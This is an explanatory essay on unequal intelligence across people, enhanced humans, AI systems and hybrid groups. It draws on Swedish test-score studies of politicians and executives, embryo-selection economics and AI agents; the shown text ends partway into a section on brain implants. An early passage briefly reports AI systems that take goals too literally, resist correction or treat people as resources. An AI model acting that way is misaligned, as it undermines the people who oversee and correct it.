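# Should we fear an unequal distribution of intelligence?

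## The question and the terms it needs

Cognitive capability is what a person, machine or group can achieve by reasoning, learning, planning and communicating. It has several dimensions and no single agreed scale. People have always had unequal amounts of it, and AI systems now differ from people and from one another in the same respects. Much of the worry about AI is about how much capability it will have, in particular whether someone will build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) and whether anybody could control it. A worry about distribution is about the gap between whoever has the most capability and everyone else, which could be dangerous even if nobody at the top is superintelligent.

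In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who studies how to measure intelligence, asked whether we should fear an unequal distribution of intelligence. He had just attended a conference at Asilomar, where he heard about AI systems that take a goal too literally, resist correction or treat people as resources. He thought these problems came mostly from too little intelligence, since a system needs intelligence to foresee consequences and to learn what others value. For the near future, he was more inclined to fear "supersilly" robots than supersmart ones. He agreed that truly intelligent, autonomous machines call for caution in the longer term, but he thought the main issue was the variance of intelligence rather than its quantity.

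He gave little argument for that move, beyond remarking that social species and human civilisations have long gained from "making, or faking, a difference in cognition power". The reasoning is easy to fill in. If everyone in a town became much better at contracts overnight, swindlers would write cleverer ones, but their victims would read them more carefully, so nobody would gain an advantage. If only one household improved, it could start winning at its neighbours' expense. The contrast between quantity and variance is less sharp than it sounds, though, because one superintelligent machine among eight billion ordinary people is itself a very unequal distribution. The idea of variance also covers unequal distributions with no superintelligence in them.

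### Four kinds of mind, and the tools in between

The distribution includes at least four kinds of mind. The first is an unaided person, such as a chess player playing without help. The second is an enhanced human, someone who is more capable than they would otherwise be because of biological or technical means. A student who takes a drug to sharpen attention would count, if the drug works. The third is an AI system, such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. The fourth is a hybrid collective, a group of people and machines that acts as one, such as a company that runs thousands of AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf, with little supervision.

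The borders are blurry. Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological parts. If so, the unaided person is mostly an idealisation. Clark and his fellow philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook or a computer can be part of its user's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult, and automatically trusted by the user.

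*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It defines a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, so closely coupled with a thinker that removing it takes away all of the improvement it brought, or more. The loss is greater than the improvement when the user's own abilities have atrophied, leaving them worse off than before they had the tool. An AI extender is an extender that runs on AI. The paper uses translation as an example. Someone who feeds a novel into a translation program and uses the output has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the output and learns better phrasing has internalised the skill and can manage without the program. An extended translator works with the program all the time, giving it the easy sentences, translating the hard ones themselves and catching its mistakes. With a little knowledge of both languages,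 such a person translates better than either human or machine would alone.

Whether the tool counts as part of the mind affects how we measure ability and what the tool's owner may do with it. A student with an AI extender has two levels of ability, one with it and one without, so the gap between that student and a classmate depends on which one the examiner tests. If the extender is part of the customer's mind, a company that withdraws it when the customer can no longer pay is closer to injuring someone than to ending a subscription, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that this should not be allowed. They also expect extenders to model their users closely enough to manipulate them, and they worry that firms will keep a human nominally in charge so that the human takes the blame, as a doctor might for a diagnosis system's mistake.

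AlphaGo had no arms, so when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2023), Nyholm asks whether the employee had become better at Go than Lee. Vold and Chalmers both think that the more independently an AI system works, the less sense it makes to call it part of the user's mind, so on their view AlphaGo did not extend the employee's mind. Nyholm suggests that the employee had acquired a kind of artificial intelligence, because he could behave as if he were brilliant, but that he deserved no special credit for the win. This seems right, but Lee lost whether or not AlphaGo was part of the employee's mind, so the boundary of the mind matters less for who wins than it does for credit, blame and rights.

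### Why "twice as intelligent" means nothing

Hernández-Orallo's point about variance depends on measurement. Nobody can say how unequal a distribution is without a measure that works for everything in it, and in 2017 he asked whether anyone had such a measure for this mixture of people, machines and groups.

IQ cannot measure how unequally intelligence is distributed, because a score only shows where a person ranks in a comparison group. To build an IQ scale, a test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks the results, and sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15 points. A score of 130 therefore means that the person did better than about 98 per cent of the comparison group. The scale has no true zero, so a person with a score of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with 70, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot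 as a day at 10°C. The publisher also resets the spread to 15 points with each new sample, so if intelligence became far more unequal over a century, scores based on a new sample would look exactly as they do now.

The more recent *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with 18 scales: eleven for cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, five for fields of knowledge, and two for features that make any task harder, such as sheer volume. A rubric rates how much of each a task demands, from 0 to 5 and above, and an AI system gets an ability level on the same scales. Suppose a system has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a task has demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system has only 2, and its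 higher ability on the third scale does not make up for this.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to tie these levels to the whole human population. If *p* is the share of the world's people who would get a task right, the task's level is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

If the base *B* is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had language models use results from existing school and reasoning tests to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles and 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science.

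The steps also differed greatly in size. One step up the attention scale cut the estimated number of people who succeed by a factor of about 17, and one step up the knowledge scale by about 5. The slope for social cognition had the wrong sign, probably because there were too few difficult examples. This is a problem because bargaining and persuasion depend on reading other people. The data in both projects also come from individual people and individual language models, so they don't cover the company with its thousands of agents. For now, the size of a gap usually means a difference in results on a particular task, such as an exam mark or a price.

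### From capability to power

Power, as distinct from capability, is the ability to get what one wants when others want something else. A landlord who raises the rent over a tenant's protests has power over the tenant, no matter which of them is more intelligent.

Capability can bring absolute and positional benefits. An absolute benefit does not depend on what others have. When a researcher finds a cure, the patient recovers regardless of how capable other people are. A positional benefit exists only because others have less, and it comes at their expense. A buyer who can guess a seller's lowest price gets a used car for $500 less, and the seller is $500 poorer. If the seller could guess the buyer's limit equally well, most of that advantage would disappear. Many abilities bring both kinds of benefit. Skill with contracts prevents honest mistakes, but it also lets one side add a clause that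 the other will overlook. An equal rise in capability for everyone keeps the absolute benefits and cancels the positional ones, which is the best argument for caring about variance.

AI agents make the distinction pressing because they can act against each other. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, separate three ways in which people's holdings of agents can be unequal:

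- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. A product on the market is not enough if the person lacks the money, the language or the skill to use it.
- Quality is how good a single agent is. It covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to outside tools, and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool access to matter most for inequality.
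- Quantity is how many agents someone can run. Several limited agents can sometimes beat one better agent, particularly when they differ from one another, but near-identical copies run into sharply diminishing returns.

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier technological divides because an agent acts as a delegate. Someone with a thousand agents is more like an employer than like the owner of a very good calculator. When two people's agents negotiate, the better agent may gain at the other person's expense, which bargaining experiments can test. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is a forecast. Cheap agents could instead reduce inequality by giving poorer people the kind of legal or financial help that only richer people can buy today.

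### One brain each

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) starts from the fact that, in human labour, "everyone has exactly one brain". Talent and schooling make some people much more productive than others, but nobody can accumulate brains or leave them to their children. There is no such limit on how much capital a person can own. AI is capital that does the brain's kind of work, and its owner can copy it almost instantly onto as much hardware as is available.

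Growiec and colleagues therefore expect human skill to be the most evenly spread of the three, physical capital less evenly, and AI services least evenly. They support this ranking indirectly, with US estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The estimates are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. None of these measures who commands AI. How much a concentration of AI would widen the gap in incomes depends partly on the share of all income that AI comes to earn.

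Rich people have always been able to buy extra intelligence by hiring people. Kings had clerks, and companies have research departments. Sharp and colleagues note that societies already tolerate very unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers. But human workers want wages, and they can resign, talk to outsiders or refuse an order. Raising and training another one takes about twenty years, while the owner of an AI model can add copies as fast as chips and electricity allow. So AI may loosen two limits on bought intelligence, its slow supply and employers' dependence on their employees' consent.

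### Gaps that exist only on paper

Claiming a gap in intelligence can also confer power, even when the real gap is small or absent. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the use of such claims back to Aristotle, who argued that people with more reason should rule and that those without it were slaves by nature. European colonisers later justified taking the land of the peoples they conquered by claiming that those peoples were mentally inferior.

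Psychologists used intelligence tests to put numbers on such claims. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists in the eugenics movement, which wanted people it judged inferior to have fewer children, adapted it to rank everybody. During the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million recruits, and in 1923 one of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then, according to Cave, his work had contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws.

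Cave takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound. His concern is with what people do with the word, and Cave, in *Intelligence*, an earlier essay, had already argued that calling someone intelligent is also a judgment on what that person may do. The same could happen with machines: a government or a company that persuades others its AI knows best may win a deference that the system has not earned. But the history also counts against Hernández-Orallo's question. Cave suspects that the fear of domination by smarter machines borrows from the old belief that the cleverer party naturally rules. If that belief is an ideology and not a law of nature, some large gaps in capability will produce no power whatever. Only particular cases can show which ones do, and four questions are worth putting to each:

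- How large is the gap? The answer should come from a measured difference on a task that matters, and not from the say-so of whoever claims to be ahead.
- Is the benefit positional? If it is absolute, the people with less capability may lose nothing and may even share in it.
- Can the owner accumulate the capability? A talent stops at one brain and one lifetime. A model with a small advantage can use it in a million negotiations at once.
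- What holds the owner back? It might be a rival of similar strength, a law, the cost of running the thing, or the need for other people to cooperate.

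## Ordinary people: test scores, pay and office in Sweden

People differed in cognitive capability long before machines could help them, and Sweden is a good place to study how much power those differences bring. For decades the Swedish military tested almost every man at about 18, and researchers can link his scores to later records of his job, pay and any election he stood in. Conscription applied only to men, so the scores don't cover women.

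The examination took two days. A written test covered inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension, and the military converted the result into a cognitive score from 1 to 9. The middle 20 per cent of men got a 5 and the top 4 per cent got a 9. One point is half a standard deviation. Like IQ, the scale only ranks people. A psychologist also interviewed conscripts and gave them a leadership score from 1 to 9, based on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Conscripts had good reason to try hard, because better results led to more rewarding postings.

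### Politicians

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores to the party lists for Swedish elections from 1982 to 2010. The lists named more than 200,000 candidates, about 50,000 of whom won a seat, and the scores cover the men among them born between 1951 and 1980. The average cognitive score rose with the level of office. It was 5.1 in the population, 5.6 among unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils, 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament.

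The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 80 per cent of men. The average mayor outscored about 75 per cent. Mayors have a lot of power in Sweden, where municipalities run the schools, child care and care for the elderly and spend about a quarter of GDP. Many politicians would rather be a mayor than an ordinary member of parliament.

Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other professions in 2011, when the politicians' averages were slightly lower:

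| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Cognitive scores alone do not decide who governs Sweden. Doctors score half a standard deviation higher than members of parliament on cognitive tests, yet they earn less and have to obey the laws that parliament passes. A seat in parliament is a positional benefit, because one candidate's win is another's loss. Constituents may still gain from having an able representative, but Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

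### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the test scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. Only 148 ran a large one, with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83 per cent of men, had a higher leadership score than 92 per cent, and was taller than 74 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, but their median pay was higher than that of 99.9 per cent of the population.

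Suppose the people in a country of ten million had the same distribution of scores as the Swedish men. Then 17 per cent of them, or 1.7 million, would score higher than the median chief executive of a large company. Even if the country had several times the 148 such posts held by the Swedish men, practically all of the 1.7 million would be doing something else.

The same percentile also shows how much a high score improves the odds of becoming a chief executive. About 216,000 men in the sample scored above the median chief executive. By definition, they included about half of the 148 chief executives, or one man in 2,900, compared with about one in 14,000 among the million or so men who scored lower. Almost none of the high scorers ran a large company, but they were about five times as likely to do so as the other men.

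Adams and colleagues combined cognitive score, leadership score and height, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent on this combined measure, but more than 60,000 men had a similar or better combination. Many able people don't want to run a company, but about 18,000 of these men worked in corporate management, and 3,610 of those already ran smaller companies. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have turned down a bigger job.

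The weights were 58 per cent for the leadership score, 31 per cent for the cognitive score and 12 per cent for height. By this estimate, an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

### The top 1 per cent of earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that, among 59,000 Swedish men, cognitive ability rose strongly with wages over most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 per cent of men. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Bol suggested in a University of Amsterdam (2023) press release that luck, along with the social environment a person is born into, probably plays a major role in who earns the most.

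Pay also depends on the industry someone works in. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg used Swedish test scores to ask whether pay in finance had soared because the industry was attracting more talented people. They found that talent in finance had not improved, either on average or at the top, and concluded that finance workers were increasingly paid more than their skills would earn elsewhere.

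In Finland and Norway, by contrast, average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners instead of levelling off. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) covers more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, who scored only about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent.

The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is age. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, a blog post comparing the studies, points out that the Swedish plateau is clearest in the tenth year of a man's career, when a typical graduate is about 32. In the twentieth year, ability keeps rising with income at the top. The Finnish and Norwegian men were between 35 and 45. Many able people study for longer and reach their highest pay later, so some of them would not yet be among the top earners at 32.

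Other explanations seem weaker. The top 1 per cent of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, so chance could explain the small dip at the very top, but hardly a plateau across several percentiles. The choice of scale does not seem to matter much. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, an earlier reply to Keuschnigg and colleagues, reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top with either percentiles or standardised values. The countries could really differ, but Adams and colleagues found that the average ability of Swedish chief executives rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of their pay. This is some evidence against a ceiling in Sweden, though chief executives may not be typical of top earners.

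The two studies disagree mostly about the slope, so their disagreement matters less for power than it might seem. In both, top earners score roughly one standard deviation above the baseline, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the Swedish study measures from the average man and the other from the median earner. Bratsberg and colleagues also found that some high-scoring men earned very little, while men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top. A reasonable score therefore seems to be generally needed for high pay but does not guarantee it.

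### How much of this is ability?

These studies are observational, so something else, most obviously a well-off family, could cause both the high scores and the success. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between them was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background cannot explain most of the politicians' advantage. Councillors' fathers were also spread across the income distribution almost exactly as other men were, whereas the fathers of doctors and chief executives tended to be well paid.

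Family background does not fully explain the link between test scores and pay either. Adams and colleagues found that a cognitive score one standard deviation higher went with about 10 per cent higher pay, after they allowed for leadership score, height and a few well-paid occupations. Between brothers with the same level and field of education, the difference was about 7 per cent. But brothers can differ in health, friends, ambition and luck, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of ability.

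Education is harder to separate from ability. The men took the test before university, so a degree could not have raised their scores, although earlier schooling could have. Among chief executives, the pay difference associated with cognitive ability fell by more than half when Adams and colleagues adjusted for education. Employers may be rewarding the degree rather than the ability, or ability may help people get the degree, in which case adjusting for education hides part of ability's effect.

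Personality causes a similar problem. The psychologist saw each conscript's cognitive result before the interview, so a high result may have improved the leadership score. Personality also affects which careers people choose. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that extraverts tend to get less education and more work experience, while cognitive ability and conscientiousness lead to more education and well-paid jobs. Cognitive ability probably helps people get ahead, but by less than raw comparisons suggest.

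### Why the link to power is loose

One reason is that human ability varies within a fairly narrow range. A man who outscores 83 per cent of his countrymen has more than a million rivals who are at least as able. A company that finds him too expensive or difficult can hire one of them, which limits what he can demand.

Each person also has only one body and one working day. Adams and colleagues found that the average large company had about 2,400 times the assets of the average small one, but its chief executive scored only about 0.6 standard deviations higher in cognitive ability than the small company's. Thousands of employees do most of the large company's work, and the chief executive's power comes from directing them.

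Some economists argue that even small differences in ability between chief executives matter a great deal. A decision that adds 0.1 per cent to a company's value is worth 50 million kronor if the company is worth 50 billion, but only 20,000 if it is worth 20 million. Large companies should therefore pay a lot for a slightly better chief executive. The Swedish data fit this argument only loosely. Cognitive ability, leadership score and height together accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the size of the companies that the men ran. Pay also seems to depend more on the size of the company than on the chief executive's ability. Doubling a company's assets went with about 18 per cent higher pay for its chief executive, compared with about 7 per cent for an extra standard deviation of cognitive ability.

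A person needs other people's cooperation to get and keep such a post, which may be why the leadership score predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score did. In politics, parties rank the candidates on their lists, and voters seldom change the order. Dal Bó and colleagues found that parties put abler candidates nearer the top, apparently more so where elections were close. Elections can also remove able mayors when their party loses power. Left-wing parties governed 73 per cent of municipalities in 1998 and 41 per cent in 2006.

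The law limits what people can do with a post. A mayor cannot set his own salary, because the municipal council decides it. A Swedish company has to file its accounts within seven months of the end of its financial year, or it risks fines and forced liquidation.

Ownership gives people power that depends much less on their ability or on anyone's vote, and families can pass a company on to their children far more reliably than a high cognitive score. Men who ran a company that their family had founded before them had an average score of 5.7, compared with 6.3 for the heads of companies outside family control. Adams and colleagues suggest that connections and early business experience may make up for some of the difference, and that these families may settle for less ability because they choose from a small pool of relatives.

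## Embryo selection and brain implants: enhanced people

Parents cannot reliably pass on a high IQ because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so even full siblings differ a lot. Siblings' scores typically correlate at about 0.5, which means two siblings are on average 12 IQ points apart. Several American companies now let parents choose among their embryos, and others are developing brain implants that some founders hope will make healthy adults more capable. If either method worked well and stayed expensive, rich families could buy greater cognitive ability, and they could pass on the gains from embryo selection to their descendants.

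### How a clinic selects an embryo

Embryo selection, which doesn't alter anyone's genes, begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once, and a clinic collects the eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for about five days. An embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo. A testing company reads the DNA in those cells and in the parents' blood or saliva, as NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes.

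For each embryo, the company calculates a polygenic score, which is a sum of many small genetic effects:

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of genetic variant $j$ that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that variant. Researchers estimate the weights from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each variant has a tiny effect, but a score can add up millions of them. The parents then choose an embryo to transfer to the womb. If they care only about intelligence, they usually choose the one with the highest score.

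The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)] \times 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2}$$

The first term is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R²* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves *R²* because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents.

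| Share of variation explained (*R²*) | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.15 | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.19 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.33 | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

Doubling the number of embryos increases the gain by only about a third, so paying for more rounds of IVF doesn't help a couple very much. A more accurate genetic score helps more, but its benefit is limited too. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, estimated that common genetic variants explain at least 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 9 points.

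Real gains are usually lower than the formula suggests, because scores tend to predict less well within families than between them. Parents with genetic variants associated with doing well at school also tend to have more money and more books at home. Some of a score's accuracy among unrelated people comes from these advantages, which wouldn't differ between a couple's embryos because they would all grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that the evidence for such family-level effects is strongest for cognitive and educational traits. In one British sample, a commercial score's effect was 12 per cent weaker between siblings than among unrelated people. That reduction would lower 2.8 points to 2.4, and 6.3 to 5.5. Many embryo transfers also fail to produce a baby, so some parents end up with their second or third choice.

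### What researchers expected and what companies sell

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the most that selection could achieve. If parents could see every inherited difference in ability, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred would add about 19. They expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

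Five years later, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated the average gain with the technology of the time at about 2.5 IQ points, with a very uncertain result for any one child. Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Height is easier to predict from DNA than intelligence is.

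Companies now claim two or three times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertised 14 points, but MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that this is the predicted gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the service would get an average embryo, not the worst one. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

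These figures match the formula if the score explains 19 per cent of the variation in ability, as Nucleus reports for siblings. But the company measured ability with a reasoning test of only 13 questions. Luck affects the result of such a short test and hides part of any genetic effect, so Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards. That is reasonable in principle, because genes influence ability and not luck on the day. If the test's reliability (the correlation between two sittings) is about 0.6, then before the adjustment the score explains only 11 to 12 per cent of the variation, and the gain from ten embryos is about 5.5 points.

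The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev is a prominent critic of these companies. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on his blog The Infinitesimal, he calculated that selecting from ten embryos would gain only about 6 points, even with the best score that the usual methods could produce. He put the accuracy of a score from 2022 at 4.9 per cent, which would give 3.6 points. His upper limit is only about a point from Nucleus's claim, so they disagree more about how close today's products come to that limit than about what is possible.

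Nobody outside the companies has confirmed that they come close. The British sibling test was peer-reviewed, but the firm that built the score kept the details of its method secret, so other scientists cannot rebuild it. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits, and that the company said it would appeal. The watchdog objected in particular to the suggestion that the service can identify the smartest embryo. Even if Nucleus's figures are right, the chosen child would be more intelligent than a random sibling from the same ten embryos only about seven times in ten.

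Medical bodies have been more critical. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly also select for a disease.

Nucleus's service cost $5,999 for up to 20 embryos when it launched, according to Particle.news' *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits*. By May 2026, NPR was reporting prices of up to $50,000 for embryo screening, plus the cost of IVF.

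The United States has no federal law against choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, and Germany and France also restrict testing to serious disease. These rules are hard to enforce across borders. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that British patients were asking their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to American companies to have the embryos ranked.

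### Could selection create a hereditary elite?

If Nucleus is right, parents with ten embryos can add 7 points to their child's IQ. That is a little less than half a standard deviation, enough to move an average child to the 68th percentile, and less than the average difference between two siblings. Among Swedish brothers, one standard deviation of cognitive ability was associated with about 7 per cent higher pay, so 7 points would be associated with about 3 per cent. Parents who can afford $50,000 for screening can probably do more for their child's income by investing the money in the child's name.

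A small shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. About 2.3 per cent of people have an IQ above 130. If a group's average rises by 7 points and its spread stays the same, 6.3 per cent of the group will be above 130, nearly three times as many. This is the best case for worrying about an elite, because competition for a few coveted positions takes place at the extremes. But if 1 per cent of children had been selected as embryos, they would make up less than 3 per cent of those above 130. An IQ above 130 also doesn't get people very far on its own, as the careers of able Swedish men show.

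Very few selected children have been born so far. The companies told NPR they had helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Even 1,000 a year would be about one in 3,600 American births. IVF accounts for less than 3 per cent of births in the United States, so if every IVF baby gained 7 IQ points, the national average for that year's births would rise by about 0.2 points. A larger rise would require many more people to choose IVF when they could conceive without it, and IVF is physically hard on women and carries medical risks.

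A baby born in 2027 will be an adult in 2045 and will probably not run a large company or a ministry before the 2070s, so other parents, regulators and schools have decades to respond. AI companies, by contrast, replace their best models several times a year, and customers can start using a new model the day it is released.

Repeated selection could produce a larger gain. If selected people had children only with one another, and each generation gained another 7 points, their descendants would be 35 points ahead after five generations, or around 130 years. If they had children with unselected partners instead, each child would inherit only half of their selected parent's advantage. The lead would be 7 points after one generation, 10.5 after two and 12.25 after three, and it would never exceed 14. A hereditary elite would therefore need good technology and a strict practice of having children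 only within the group, and both would have to last for more than a century. The gain per generation would probably also shrink as the useful variants became common within the group.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a method that could fit several generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would turn cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and repeat the process several times before anyone is born. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but nobody has reported a human birth from such eggs. If the method became safe for people, most of the reassuring arithmetic above would no longer apply.

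### Fairness and moral status

Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, has described the attraction of a tool that gives a child a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT", according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. MIT has a limited number of places, so if only rich parents used the tool, their children would gain at the expense of others. If all parents used it, they would spend a great deal of money and their children's chances would stay about the same.

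Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, in *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancement* (2011), put more weight on absolute benefits. People who think more clearly make fewer harmful mistakes, and inventors keep only part of the value of what they create, so other people gain too. This is a good argument for raising ability across a whole population, as many countries did when they removed lead from petrol. It is a much weaker argument for embryo selection as companies sell it now. If 1 per cent of children gained 7 points, the average would rise by only 0.07 points, too little to benefit society much. Gains this small, in so few children, are unlikely to produce either a ruling caste or a wave of new inventions.

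The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks the main danger is that enhancements will spread too slowly. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he compares them with literacy and mobile phones, which began with a few people and became more useful as they spread. Governments also gain from productive citizens, so they may pay for enhancement as they pay for schools. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, Buchanan proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would offer prizes and grants for inventions that help badly off people. If a patent owner kept an important invention scarce, the institute could license it to other producers and compensate the owner.

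Embryo selection fits this model less well than phones do. A person who cannot afford a phone this year can buy a cheaper one in five years, but nobody can be selected as an embryo after they are born. Licensing patents wouldn't help much either, because much of the price is for IVF and at least one company keeps its scoring method as a trade secret. A public body could instead build and publish its own score, since academic researchers already have access to large genetic databases.

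Even free scores would be unequal, because researchers have trained most of them on people of European descent and they work less well for others. The commercial score from the British sibling test kept about 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, although the second estimate comes from a small sample.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, worries instead that it might become morally permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the sake of enhanced ones. Most people think that a human being matters more than a mouse, and many accept experiments on mice that could save human lives. If the difference rests on mental capacities, beings with far greater capacities than ours might matter more than we do. In *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013), Agar argues that we cannot rule this out and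 should therefore avoid creating such beings.

Buchanan had already defended the opposing view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats the moral status of persons as a threshold: anyone who can respond to moral reasons and answer for their actions has full status, and being better at these things doesn't raise it. A brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a clerk who struggles with forms. Agar replies that mice can't grasp what sets persons apart from them, so our failure to imagine a higher status proves little. It is hard to see how anyone could settle this, but no enhancement on sale today is nearly large enough to test it. Siblings often differ by 12 IQ points, and hardly anyone thinks the cleverer one has a higher moral status.

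Buchanan takes seriously the danger that enhanced people might still claim a higher status without having one. He also worries that they could arrange work and politics in ways that make it hard for ordinary people to take part. Cave recounts that European colonisers needed no real gap in intelligence to justify taking other people's land. A certificate from a testing company might provide a similar justification, even if the score predicted very little.

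### Brain implants

Brain implants have helped patients far more than healthy people. Surgeons have used deep-brain stimulation for decades to relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Newer devices, brain-computer interfaces, record signals from the brain and turn them into commands. By early 2026 Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in about twenty people, most of them paralysed. They can move a cursor by intending to move.

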